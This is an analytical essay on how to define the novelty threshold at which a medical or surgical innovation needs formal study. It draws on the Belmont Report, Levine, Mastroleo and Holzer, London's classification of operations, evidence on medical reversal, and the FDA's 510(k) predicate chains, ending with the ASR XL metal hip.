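# What makes an intervention radically new: thresholds of novelty in innovation ethics

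## What the Belmont Report asks of radically new procedures

The Belmont Report sets out ethical principles for research on human beings. A national commission set up by the US Congress in 1974 published it in 1979, and US regulations still use terms it introduced. It is best known for three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The official online text, *Read the Belmont Report* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has a short section before the principles about where medical practice ends and research begins. There the Commission wrote that "radically new procedures" should "be made the object of formal research at an early stage", so that doctors learn whether they are safe and effective.

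The Commission never explained what makes a procedure radically new. In *The Belmont Report and Innovative Practice*, the bioethicist Jake Earl (2020) fairly describes its discussion of innovation as "brief and somewhat cryptic", since nearly all of it fits into one paragraph of four sentences. The omission matters because an explanation would settle which new treatments a doctor may keep offering on her own judgment and which need testing first.

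### Practice, research and innovation

The Belmont Report's paragraph on radically new procedures rests on a distinction between practice and research. Practice mostly means interventions that doctors design solely for the well-being of an individual patient and that have a reasonable expectation of success. Research means an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so add to "generalizable knowledge", which holds beyond the patient at hand. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) finds two conditions in the definition of research, a formal protocol that tests a hypothesis and an organized design for producing generalizable knowledge, and treats only the second as necessary. Federal regulations still use that condition, defining research as "a systematic investigation" with the same aim, according to Michigan State University's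 *Defining Research with Human Subjects*.

Neither definition mentions danger or novelty, so a hazardous and unprecedented procedure can still be practice. The Belmont paragraph therefore opens with the point that when a clinician departs significantly from standard practice (the accepted way of dealing with a problem), the innovation "does not, in and of itself, constitute research". Such a departure is innovative practice if the doctor makes it mainly to benefit the patient and not to gain general knowledge. Mastroleo and Holzer, in *New non-validated practice*, read the Commission as treating innovation as one kind of practice and not as a gray zone between practice and research, although Robert Levine, who advised the Commission, doubted that novelty defined the class.

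Earl's *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine* describes a 2016 case that shows how the definitions apply. A doctor, Paul Marik, had a 53-year-old patient who was dying of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after standard therapies had failed. He gave her large intravenous doses of vitamin C together with hydrocortisone (a steroid) and thiamine (vitamin B1), a treatment that nobody had tried in humans. She recovered, two more patients did well on it, and Marik persuaded his hospital to make it the local standard of care. He and his colleagues then reviewed the hospital's results and reported that mortality among patients with severe sepsis had fallen from 40.4% in late 2015 to 8.5% in early 2016. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot show that the treatment caused the drop.

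The first three treatments were practice by the Commission's definitions, because Marik meant them to help those patients and had no research protocol. They therefore did not need review as research, however experimental the mixture was. This reasoning does not cover the retrospective analysis of the results, which aimed to learn about sepsis patients in general.

What counts as a departure depends on the baseline, and Earl notes that "standard or accepted practice" is ambiguous. It could mean what doctors usually do, what the law requires or what a professional society recommends, and any of these can differ between one hospital and the country as a whole. A surgeon who insists on operating in the afternoon may break with her hospital's habits without departing from the standards of medicine. Earl's own baseline is the care that a fair-minded group of experts would endorse if they had time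 to weigh all the evidence. Nobody can look that standard up, but it has the merit that a treatment can fall short of it even when most doctors use it.

### Who has to insist on formal study

Formal study, or "formal research" in the Commission's terms, means a planned investigation with a written protocol, defined outcomes and independent review. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that oversees research on human subjects, normally does the review. The Commission's general rule was that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed, so a new treatment that enters a formal study also comes under IRB review.

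Before that point, somebody else has to notice that the treatment is new enough to need a study. The Commission made it the responsibility of "medical practice committees, for example", to insist on formal research for a major innovation. Beauchamp and Saghai trace the passage to a four-page statement of February 1976, which named hospital boards, tissue committees and professional societies among the bodies responsible. Later drafts cut the statement to four short paragraphs. The commissioners wanted closer oversight of practice but proposed no regulations for it, because their mandate covered only research and organized medicine would have fought them.

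The duty therefore falls on bodies that may not exist in a given hospital. The University of Pittsburgh, whose 2021 policy quotes the Belmont paragraph, exempts innovative practice from IRB review and refers doctors to other committees. New drugs go to a Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee, and new devices to a division chief, a department chair or a Surgical Services Oversight Committee. *Oversight in Surgical Innovation* (Gupta, Muskens and colleagues, 2018), a literature review, suggests that arrangements for new operations were less developed. It found that hospital ethics committees differed widely in standards, scope and role, and that no hospital had built them into routine surgical practice. No surgical society offered a committee to which an individual surgeon could bring a planned innovation.

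The Commission also limited this demand. In a footnote to the sentence about major innovations, it declined to make policy on social experimentation because it thought the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and it left the question to a successor body.

### Two thresholds

The paragraph contains three measures of newness. A clinician departs from standard practice "in a significant way", some procedures are "radically new", and committees must look out for a "major innovation". The Commission defined none of them. "Major" is probably another word for "radically new", because the sentence about committees begins with "thus" and follows directly from the one about radically new procedures. "Significant" must mean something weaker, because "radically new procedures of this description" refers to only some of the new, untested or different procedures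 that the Commission had just mentioned.

That gives two thresholds. A change that crosses the lower one is an innovation rather than a mere variation. An innovation that crosses the upper one, the novelty threshold, is new enough to require formal study. A doctor may offer treatments that fall between the two as ordinary care, and no one has a duty to study them formally.

Mastroleo and Holzer draw on a test from the ethicist Alex London, under which a change is significant if it alters the balance of benefit and harm in a given context. If a hospital replaces blue medical gloves with indigo ones, they would in most cases call it a mere variation. A switch from powdered latex gloves to nitrile could be significant, since latex allergies are a major concern. The test helps decide where innovation begins but not where it becomes radical, because nitrile gloves can pass it and hardly anyone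 would call them radical.

Some later writers treat the two thresholds as one. Gupta and colleagues summarize the Belmont Report as asking for formal research on innovative care that "deviates significantly from the norm". On that reading, the nitrile gloves would need a study. Earl deliberately proposes a requirement nearly as broad. He wants every innovative treatment to be rigorously researched early on, though he would let doctors work outside a study if they can justify that to reviewers.

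This vagueness has practical effects in surgery, which has no single agreed definition of an innovation. In *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation of surgical innovations*, Roberts, Zygun and colleagues (2019) observe that "significant" and "radically new" remain ill-defined, and give this as a reason North American surgeons still largely regulate themselves when they devise new operations. The exception is an operation that involves a drug or device, which brings in the national regulator.

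### Two kinds of error

If a committee sets the upper line too high, harmful or useless treatments spread without a proper test. Earl calls this "runaway diffusion", and his main example is the coronary stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. Doctors introduced stents as innovative practice in the 1980s. After comparisons with other surgical procedures in the early 1990s gave promising results, stenting became a popular first treatment for stable coronary artery disease. In the COURAGE trial of 2007, a randomized comparison of stenting plus the best drug treatment with the drug treatment alone, stenting reduced neither deaths nor heart attacks. By then, many patients had run the risks of the procedure or gone without effective alternatives, and health systems had spent scarce money on it.

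The stent example does not fully support Earl's argument. Researchers studied stents fairly early, but they compared them with other procedures rather than with drugs alone. If a committee had insisted on formal study in 1990, it might have got the same studies that misled cardiologists. A well-placed threshold prevents this error only if researchers then study the right question.

Delay also makes the error harder to correct. Doctors accept random allocation only while they are unsure which treatment is better, a state researchers call equipoise. Roberts and colleagues point out that surgeons may lose that uncertainty once an operation has spread, and then nobody can run the trial. They give the example of damage control laparotomy, in which surgeons cut short an abdominal operation on a badly injured patient, close the abdomen temporarily and finish the operation after the patient has spent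 time in intensive care. Trauma surgeons adopted it with very little evidence comparing it with completing the operation in one go.

If the threshold is too low, it hinders useful changes. IRB review takes time and money, and the reviewers are further removed from the patient than the surgeon is. Small changes are especially hard to test in a trial. It may take a very large number of patients to distinguish two versions of an operation that barely differ, and an operation that improves through a series of small changes may show no gain when a trial tests only one of them. Roberts and colleagues conclude that demanding randomized proof of each step could in some cases leave patients worse off.

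Earl's example of a lost benefit is the arterial switch, an operation for babies born with the heart's two main arteries swapped. For decades it had worse results than the alternatives, but it later proved safer and more effective. He argues that a rigorous trial during those decades would have produced a false negative and could have ended the operation's development.

The arterial switch was not a trivial change, however, so raising the novelty threshold would have been an odd way to protect it. The difficulty comes from the Commission's demand for formal research "at an early stage". A surgeon's first results with a new operation partly reflect the surgeon's own learning, and an early trial cannot easily separate that from the merits of the operation. One solution is to match the type of study to the operation's stage of development. Under the IDEAL recommendations of 2009, which Roberts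 and colleagues describe, surgeons register a protocol and report every consecutive case while the technique is still changing. A randomized trial, where possible, comes once the technique has settled. Formal research would then start early, as the Commission wanted, without judging the operation too soon.

How high to set the threshold depends on which error is worse, and there is little evidence on that. The physicians Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu think doctors should offer innovative treatments almost only within research, except where a patient's condition is very rare or dire. They estimate that under rigorous testing 35% of standard medical practices would prove useless or harmful and 55% beneficial, and innovations might fare no better. Earl replies that the proportion of failures is the wrong measure. Suppose an HIV screening test and a baldness treatment both spread widely, and one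 of them does not work. The failure rate is the same whichever one it is, but it matters enormously which one fails.

That reply seems right, and it is a reason against any threshold that measures only newness. A committee needs to know how serious the consequences would be if the new procedure turned out badly, and how well anyone could predict this from existing knowledge.

### Four criteria for the upper line

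Four features of a procedure bear on those questions. The first is its distance from validated precedent, or how much it differs from earlier interventions that have enough evidence of safety and effectiveness for routine use. The second is whether it has a new mechanism, producing its effects through causal steps that earlier treatments did not use. The third is whether its risk profile is unknown, so that doctors cannot yet list the harms it can cause or judge how likely, severe and reversible they are. The fourth is exposure, which is the number of people the procedure can affect, including people who did not choose it, and how fast that number grows.

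## Newness or lack of validation

The Commission singled out these procedures because they were new. Robert Levine, the doctor who wrote its definitions of research and practice, came to think that the defining feature should have been that nobody has shown them to be safe and effective. That can be just as true of a treatment doctors have used for fifty years. If he is right, a novelty threshold covers only some of the treatments that need formal study.

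### How Levine changed his mind

Levine, then chief of clinical pharmacology at Yale, wrote a paper in July 1975 as a special consultant to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. In the paper, printed in the *Appendix to Belmont Report*, he defined "innovative therapy" as therapy that differs from accepted practice because doctors have not yet tested it enough to satisfy their peers or a regulator. He took his model from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a new drug to go through several phases of human trials before general sale. A drug in the second or third phase, when patients with the disease receive it, would count as innovative until it passed those trials.

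Two months later, in an addendum to the paper, Levine changed the test to separate innovative therapy from ordinary practice "by virtue of its newness". This covered new kinds of treatment as well as old treatments given for a new purpose, on a new dose schedule or in a new combination. Using aspirin, an old painkiller, to prevent blood clots was therefore an innovation. Levine saw that this definition would include far too much, because doctors adjust doses and surgeons depart from the textbook all the time. He limited the category to "substantive" innovations, a term about as vague as the Commission's later "significant".

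By 1979 Levine had gone back to defining these practices by their lack of suitable validation. "Novelty is not the attribute that defines this class of practices", he wrote in *Clarifying the Concepts of Research Ethics* (1979), in a passage that Mastroleo and Holzer quote. He proposed the name "nonvalidated practices" and wanted to give up the word "innovation".

Levine's reasoning starts from the Belmont definition of practice. A surgeon may intend an untried operation solely to help the patient, but it lacks the "reasonable expectation of success" that the definition also requires, because surgeons have not tested it often or well enough. When the operation was invented does not matter. This reasoning also fits the Commission's purpose in calling for formal research, which was to find out whether a procedure is safe and effective. A trial can supply that missing evidence, but a procedure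 stops being new over time even if nobody tests it.

Levine did not maintain the distinction between newness and lack of validation. In a 2004 HHS interview (*Robert Levine*), he spoke of "some new practices" and gave "non-validated practices" and "innovative practices" as other names for them.

### A definition that needs both

Mastroleo and Holzer think Levine was right about validation but wrong to discard novelty. They define innovative practice as "new non-validated practice", and each part of the phrase is a separate condition.

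"New" means the first or recent use of an intervention that makes a significant change. Uses anywhere in the world count, so a treatment with thirty years of use in the United States is not new when a hospital in Argentina first adopts it. The definition deliberately sets no number of uses after which a new treatment becomes long-standing, to leave questions of regulation open. That is reasonable for a definition, but a committee applying a threshold still needs a way to tell when a use is no longer recent.

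"Non-validated" means that the evidence of safety or efficacy is insufficient for regular healthcare. Mastroleo and Holzer do not insist on randomized trials, since the right kind of evidence varies from case to case. They also exclude treatments that cannot achieve their physiological aim, such as an antifungal drug for a heart attack, as futile rather than innovative. That leaves treatments with too little evidence for routine use but enough to offer a patient who has no good alternative. The 2020 article *What is a reasonable framework for new non-validated treatments?* adds that a non-validated treatment may still have some support. For example, it may have worked in other conditions through the same mechanism. The article describes using a treatment without any practical or theoretical precedent as a "total blind shot".

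"Practice" means that the main aim is to benefit individual patients, which excludes clinical trials. A treatment can qualify even if it fails or the doctor acts irresponsibly. Mastroleo and Holzer want a definition that covers bad innovations as well as good ones, so that calling a treatment innovative does not imply that it is good. They include the case of Jim Gass, who spent $300,000, including travel, on stem cell injections at private clinics in Mexico, China and Argentina after a stroke. He developed a tumor of fast-growing cells in his lower spine. His case is an awkward example, though, because it is doubtful that there was enough evidence for the injections even as a last resort.

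With novelty and validation as separate conditions, medical practice divides into four classes. Mastroleo and Holzer give these examples:

| | New | Long-standing |
|---|---|---|
| Not validated | Umbilical cord blood transplant for Fanconi anemia, 1988 | Routine episiotomy, 2009 |
| Validated | Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukemia, early 2000s | Amoxicillin for infections, 2018 |

Only the case in the top left cell is innovative practice. Matthew Farrow was a five-year-old with Fanconi anemia, an inherited disease in which the bone marrow fails. He had no reasonable alternative, and doctors gave him blood from his baby sister's umbilical cord based on evidence that included animal studies. It was the first successful cord blood transplant. Amoxicillin, in the opposite corner, is an antibiotic that doctors have used for decades.

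The other two cells count against equating novelty with lack of validation. Imatinib was a new leukemia drug, but it had gone through randomized trials before doctors used it routinely. Episiotomy, a cut that a doctor makes to ease a baby's birth, became common in the first half of the twentieth century without adequate evidence. Mastroleo and Holzer compare treating the two properties as the same to assuming that a white bird is a swan because most swans are white.

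Some authors conflate newness with lack of validation. *Ethics, Evidence Based Sports Medicine, and the Use of Platelet Rich Plasma* classes prolotherapy, an injection treatment for injured joints and tendons, as "novel" because it lacks robust evidence, even though doctors have used it since the late nineteenth century.

Mastroleo and Holzer also object that Levine's definition would make routine episiotomy an innovation, although nobody would call it one today. This objection is weak because Levine had proposed to stop using the word "innovation". He could accept that episiotomy is old and still say that it needs a study.

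Their practical argument is better. With a new, unvalidated treatment, a hospital has to decide whether to use it at all and when to begin a trial. An old unvalidated treatment is already in wide use, so the task is to gather evidence about something doctors take for granted, and to get them to stop using it if the evidence is unfavorable.

Even so, the cell for old, unvalidated practices is too broad. Mastroleo and Holzer themselves say there is sound evidence that routine episiotomy lacks a net benefit, so it no longer lacks evidence. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, separate practices that evidence has contradicted from those that remain unproven. Doctors should give up contradicted practices, while unproven ones still need to be studied.

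### New combinations of old procedures

A treatment is validated for a particular use, and Mastroleo and Holzer illustrate the consequences with a case from the bioethics literature. Molly Nash, born in 1994, had a more aggressive type of Fanconi anemia than Matthew Farrow. At the time, a bone marrow transplant from an unrelated donor succeeded in about 18% of cases, while one from a sibling could succeed in up to 65%. She had no suitable match, so her parents decided to have another child who could be a donor.

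Doctors used three procedures. They created embryos outside the body by in vitro fertilization. They then used preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which tests embryos before transfer to the womb, first to find an embryo without the disease and then to find a match for Molly. Her brother Adam was born in 2000, and doctors transplanted blood from his umbilical cord into Molly. By then, each procedure had enough evidence for regular use in its usual role, but the combination still counted as experimental, and insurers did not cover it.

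Levine's 1975 addendum had already included new combinations of old treatments. The combination in the Nash case was both new and unvalidated, so the case gives no reason to prefer newness over lack of validation as the test. It does show that a committee cannot clear a treatment by checking each of its parts separately.

A doctor could have made a fair estimate of the odds for the Nashes' whole sequence of treatment from the record of each step. Their doctors carried out the steps one after another, and there is no obvious reason why a cord blood transplant should work differently because the parents had selected the donor as an embryo. Marik's sepsis mixture was harder to judge this way, because substances given together can interact in the patient's body, and doctors cannot rule that out from separate records for each substance.

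### Standard treatments that failed

The best support for Levine comes from treatments that were standard for years before a trial showed that they did not work. Prasad and Cifu call this medical reversal. Heart stents for stable coronary disease, Earl's example of runaway diffusion, had been in use for about twenty years when they failed in the COURAGE trial. Earl adds that a later trial found them no better than a placebo even for chest pain. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives the example of encainide, flecainide and moricizine, three drugs that doctors used to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Levine's paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects lists routine tonsillectomy and several operations for coronary artery disease among the dangerous procedures that surgeons had abandoned.

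In 2005, a committee looking for new procedures would have had no reason to examine stents, but one looking for missing validation would have, if it realized that validation was missing. That would have been hard to recognize, because a lack of validation is often obvious only after someone has run the right trial, and many cardiologists believed that the early comparisons with other procedures had settled the question.

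Beauchamp and Saghai report that the commissioners were alarmed at how much ordinary care relied on inadequately tested treatments, and that they did not accept a treatment's popularity as evidence that it worked. But the commissioners never agreed on what would count as validation. Some thought only rigorous trials could provide it, while others allowed for different methods.

### How much standard practice would fail

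Prasad and Cifu estimate that 55% of standard practices are beneficial and 35% are useless or harmful. One of their two sources is a review of thousands of treatments by the British Medical Journal's Clinical Evidence project. According to The New York Times' *Why doctors offer treatments that may not help* (2019), the review found evidence of some benefit for just over 40% of the treatments, while 6% were unlikely to help, 3% were ineffective or harmful, and the effects of the remaining 50% were unknown.

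The other source allows a guess about that unknown half. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and picked out those that tested a medical practice. It counted a reversal when an established practice turned out no better than a lesser treatment. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive (HospiMedica, *Reversal of established medical practice common*).

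A simple way to combine the two is to assume that the unknown half would fare as the tested practices did. This adds 19 percentage points to the beneficial group and 20 to the useless or harmful group, for totals of roughly 60% and 29%, with about a tenth undecided. Prasad and Cifu also leave a tenth undecided, but their figures are less favorable, presumably because they weighted the evidence somewhat differently.

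The result depends heavily on the 40%, and later reviews have found lower rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, from 2019, covers 3,017 trials and identifies 396 reversals among the 1,644 that tested established practices, or 24%. Using 24% instead of 40% lowers the useless or harmful share in the calculation above from 29% to 21%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports a still lower rate in cancer medicine, with 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

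None of these is a random sample of medicine. Researchers have more reason to test an old practice if they already doubt it, which pushes the rate up. The definition of an established practice may also be too loose. A peer reviewer for eLife raised this question about the 2019 review and wanted evidence that guidelines had recommended the practices or that doctors had used them widely. If some had never caught on, they were simply new ideas that failed in trials.

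Prasad and Cifu also apply the estimate to innovations, but the evidence for doing so conflicts. In the 2013 study, new practices did much better than established ones, with 756 articles finding the new practice superior and only 165 finding it no better. Earl, however, cites a finding that only 10–15% of clinical trials of new drugs show a benefit. Publication bias toward successes probably explains part of the gap.

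Earl's objection that proportions leave out the size of benefits and harms would stand even if the percentages were exact. Suppose that 55 treatments each add a week to a patient's life and 35 each take away a month. Patients lose time overall, although most of the treatments work. If the 55 each add a month and the 35 each take away a week, the percentages are the same but patients gain far more time than they lose. The number of patients who receive each treatment also matters. Science-Based Medicine's *The science of clinical trials* points out that the Clinical Evidence figures count treatments and don't measure how often doctors use each one. Half of all treatments could be of unknown value while most patients receive the proven ones.

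So the figures don't establish Prasad and Cifu's conclusion that doctors should keep innovations inside research. They do support Levine's narrower point that long use is poor evidence that a treatment works. Even at the lowest of these rates, about one in eight established practices failed when tested.

### What newness adds

Even if validation is what matters, newness is a useful warning that it may be missing. When a doctor gives a treatment that no human has ever received, nobody can have data on how patients fare with it. Treatments like imatinib are exceptions, because they have already been through trials when they are new to ordinary practice, but even they carry some uncertainty. Mastroleo and Holzer note that some rare side effects appear only after thousands or tens of thousands of uses.

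Newness is also easier to recognize than lack of validation. A surgeon usually knows when she is about to do something nobody in her field has done before. But someone has to read the literature, and often debate what it shows, to find out whether an accepted operation has adequate evidence.

The other contribution is Levine's 1975 argument about when to test an innovation. He observed that when doctors first try an innovation on patients, they can predict very little about its risks or benefits, and that their predictions improve with each repetition, faster if they work under something close to research conditions. He therefore wanted controlled experiments during the innovation, not after it had become customary. He made an exception for emergencies, such as a dying patient with no other option in a hospital not equipped to collect the data.

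His evidence that waiting makes study harder was a review of old drugs. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences, under contract to the FDA, began checking whether drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962 worked for the uses their manufacturers claimed. Its 1969 report graded the drugs from effective to ineffective and recommended how to get better data on those in between. Six years later the FDA was still carrying out the recommendations, and many of the doubtful drugs were still on sale without that data. A new treatment can be tested in a trial before doctors form habits and companies come to depend on the sales.

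Hospitals also have limited capacity for trials. *Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty* takes a position close to Levine's, that doctors should offer all unvalidated care within trials designed to serve the patients in them. If half of all treatments are of unknown value, no hospital could start all of those trials at once. A rule for new treatments would require far fewer trials, and it would apply when a study is cheapest and most likely to change what doctors do.

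Such a rule does not cover old, untested treatments, though the Commission originally meant to include them. Its boundaries statement of February 1976 gave the committees that review medical practice a duty to develop ways of appraising insufficiently validated procedures already in use. Beauchamp and Saghai found that the Commission cut this passage from the Belmont Report and revived it, in a limited form, in a later volume on health services that the federal government ran or paid for.

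## Distance from validated precedent

A committee judging how far a procedure is from validated precedent has to decide which earlier procedures to compare it with and which differences to count.

### Where to measure from

A hospital could compare a new procedure with what its own staff do, with national practice, with practice anywhere in the world or with some ideal. The choice of baseline can change whether the procedure counts as new. An operation used in the United States for thirty years is a large step for an Argentine hospital, but it isn't new on Mastroleo and Holzer's baseline, which is worldwide practice.

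A wide baseline suits the novelty threshold better than a local one. A formal study is meant to find out what nobody yet knows, and thirty years of American results are evidence for a surgeon in Buenos Aires who takes up the technique, at least if her patients resemble the American ones. The local baseline reflects a real risk, because a surgical team's first cases often go worse than its later ones, but the obvious remedies for that are training and supervision.

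But worldwide use of a treatment doesn't show that it works. Earl's "idealized expert-consensus standard" avoids this problem by using what fair-minded experts would endorse as the baseline. If the experts could not agree on one treatment, the standard becomes a list, and a doctor who chooses anything on it has not departed from the standard. If they would recommend only supportive care, as for some incurable illnesses, any active treatment is a departure.

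That last rule shows a limit of Earl's standard. Suppose one doctor gives a patient with an incurable illness a familiar drug at its usual dose, and another gives the same patient an untried gene therapy. Both have departed from the standard, but it provides no way to classify the gene therapy as the larger departure. Earl needed only to separate innovative practice from ordinary care, which is the lower of the Belmont Report's two thresholds. Applying the upper one requires some idea of how large the departure is.

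His standard does at least make evidence part of the baseline. London (2006) argues in *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints* that concentrating on departures from common practice makes sense only if someone has verified that the common practice works. If the usual operation is unproven, a new operation's close resemblance to it offers little reassurance.

### Is every operation unique?

Some surgeons would say that nobody can measure the distance between operations. A factory can make millions of nearly identical tablets, but an operation is a plan that a team carries out on one body, and its details change with the patient, the surgeon and the surgeon's experience. London calls the view that these differences justify the light oversight of surgery "surgical exceptionalism". On the strongest version of this view, every operation is a new answer to a new problem, so all surgery is innovation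 and there is no standard practice to depart from.

London replies with what he calls the dilemma of dynamism. Exceptionalists believe that operations vary constantly and that this variation deserves protection because it leads to progress. If new operations differ too much from old ones for surgeons to compare them, surgeons cannot learn from past cases, and there is no reason to call the changes progress. If surgeons can compare them, they have a baseline for telling improvements from mere variations. Others can use that baseline too, so surgery loses its claim to special treatment.

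This seems decisive against the strong view. It is less effective against a moderate version, which holds only that strict rules designed for drugs would cause delay and stifle good ideas in surgery. London accepts that the remaining disagreement is practical. Both sides think surgeons can compare operations but disagree about which methods of comparison are reliable and feasible.

### Sorting operations by goal and means

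To make such comparisons, London sorts operations into genera and species, roughly as a biologist sorts animals. An operation's genus depends on its target endpoint, the result the surgeon most directly sets out to achieve. Three operations for breast cancer, for example, belong to different genera. A radical mastectomy removes the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes. A modified radical mastectomy removes the breast and often the lymph nodes in the armpit. A lumpectomy removes only the tumor and a border of normal tissue.

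The species depends on the means. A surgeon can often reach the same endpoint through a traditional open incision or through small openings with a camera (laparoscopy), and these count as two species of one genus. A procedure can therefore be new because its endpoint is new or because it reaches a familiar endpoint by means outside the range that surgeons accept.

The sorting could go on forever, since every step consists of smaller steps. A surgeon can make an incision with a scalpel or a laser and close a wound with stitches or staples. Counting every such difference would lead back to the view that each operation is unique. To stop this regress, London counts a difference only if it is likely to change the operation's "net therapeutic advantage".

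London takes the term "net therapeutic advantage" from the ethicist Benjamin Freedman. It covers a treatment's effects on the disease, the symptoms and the patient's ability to function, minus its side effects. London also includes how reliably other competent teams can perform the operation, which he calls projectability. An operation that only a few exceptional surgeons can do safely therefore has a lower net therapeutic advantage than a simple one, even if those surgeons get equally good results with both.

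London illustrates this rule with a surgeon who wears blue gloves instead of transparent ones, which is the source of the glove example that Mastroleo and Holzer discuss. Hernia repair is a more realistic case. Surgeons repair groin hernias in many ways and argue fiercely about them, but London quotes a surgeon, Meakins, who thinks the choice of technique often makes no difference. If so, the techniques can all count as one procedure. Where a small variation does affect the outcome, the procedure has to be defined more narrowly.

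London's scheme sorts changes into categories but does not measure their distance from precedent, and a new genus is not necessarily further away than a new species. A lumpectomy has a different endpoint from a mastectomy but requires little that a breast surgeon has not done before. A switch from open to laparoscopic surgery keeps the endpoint but changes what the surgeon can see and feel and which skills she needs. By London's own rule, the better measure of distance is how much a change might alter the net therapeutic advantage, whatever its level in the scheme.

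### The missing causal knowledge

To apply the rule, a committee has to know how a change affects patients. This is easy with glove color, but with most serious innovations it is what a formal study would reveal. The committee seems to need the study's results before it can decide whether to require the study. Checklists for judging how far a procedure departs from usual practice have the same problem.

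London recognizes that judgments of similarity rest on beliefs about causes, so he proposes investigating those beliefs directly instead of arguing about how to classify the procedure. The duty to investigate grows with the uncertainty about a treatment's merits, and the method should fit the question. A large randomized trial suits a comparison between well-defined alternatives. While a technique is still changing, surgeons can enter every case in a database or run a tracker trial, which follows a procedure through successive versions. If a change affects only one component of an operation and one system of the body, routine quality monitoring may be enough.

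These cheaper methods can work. London cites a comparison in which statistical models built from Duke University's database of heart patients agreed well with the three major randomized trials of coronary bypass surgery. He adds that such databases are most reliable when a treatment has a large effect and doctors understand the disease well. They are less suited to detecting a small change for the worse.

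His answer is more useful to a surgeon planning her next case than to a committee drawing a line, because it replaces the line with a sliding scale. The committee can still draw one by asking whether there is a credible way for a change to affect patients, even if it doesn't know what the effect would be. Nobody can suggest one for the color of a glove, but an engineer would immediately ask how a larger metal ball in an artificial hip affects wear. The test fails when a change harms patients in a way nobody had thought of.

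Surgeons' own impressions are a poor substitute for study. London points out that informal reports of a series of patients tend to include favorable cases and rarely separate the effect of the operation from the natural course of the disease. Minor variations can then seem very important, which encourages other surgeons to invent more of them. Some of this effort is wasted. Hoffmann, Hossaini and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting Modifications in Surgical Innovation*, note that surgeons share what they learn from each case so informally that several may refine the same step at once, or repeat a change that has already harmed patients elsewhere. They also found no agreed definition of a modification to an operation that is still evolving. Without one, nobody can reliably count the changes between today's version and an earlier one.

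### A legal test of distance

American regulation of medical devices includes a test of distance from precedent, the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro's defense of the process, reports that about 98% of the devices that need review before sale go through it.

Congress created the system for regulating medical devices in 1976, when many devices were already on the market. It divided devices into three classes by risk, from toothbrushes at the bottom to the most dangerous implants at the top. Any new type of device automatically goes into the top class. Its manufacturer must then normally either obtain premarket approval, which requires independent evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective, or ask the FDA to move the device to a lower class. A manufacturer can avoid both steps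 by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. With that precedent, it does not have to prove from scratch that its device works.

*The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for its staff and companies, sets out how reviewers decide. They first ask whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If it does, they compare the technology, including the materials, design and energy source. A device with significantly different technology can still pass if the differences do not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on sale.

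The structure is close to London's. Intended use corresponds to the target endpoint, technology corresponds to the means, and a technical difference matters only through its effect on patients. The guidance also shows how the FDA deals with missing causal knowledge. Reviewers ask whether a difference raises a significant concern that did not apply to the predicate, so they do not have to predict its effect at the outset.

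In one of the FDA's examples, a new tool for dissecting embryos uses a laser, while its predicate is mechanical. The new tool fails the test because reviewers have to ask what the heat does to the embryo, which they never had to ask about the older tool. A knee implant with a new coating can pass, because reviewers already ask of any coating whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how firmly the implant is fixed. The FDA adds that it rarely turns a device down for raising different questions, although new devices often differ technically from their predicates.

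In its 1986 guidance, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the agency warned that reading equivalence too narrowly would delay useful devices and burden companies, while reading it too broadly would let devices with new risks onto the market without adequate control.

### Chains of predicates

Once the FDA has cleared a device, that device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Small differences can add up along this chain, so the newest device may have little in common with the oldest even if each is substantially equivalent to its predicate.

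The chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These counts are underestimates because the records did not identify a device's predicates in 128 cases.

When a device has many ancestors, a reviewer might have to go back through many of them to find one that somebody tested in patients. In some cases there is none, because the devices on sale in 1976 entered the system without any such test. A large number of ancestors does not prove that the design has changed much, since many of them may be nearly identical.

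### The ancestry of a metal hip

The best-known chain of predicates ends with the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and socket made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA records to trace its predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the socket and 15 of the ball and its sleeve.

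DePuy had already taken some of the later steps with its own products. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance records, lists an earlier ASR cup that the agency cleared in August 2005. That cup had three predicates, including DePuy's own line of metal-on-metal cups. Another ASR cup followed in January 2008.

The regulatory news service RAPS reported the researchers' findings in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The FDA had accepted the ASR XL because of its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball, which was similar to earlier ones but larger. Each feature resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The Nash case had the same gap, since the procedures had a record only individually.

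The chain went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips. This poor record did not matter under the 510(k) rules, because reviewers had to compare the new hip with its predicates, not ask how the original hips had turned out.

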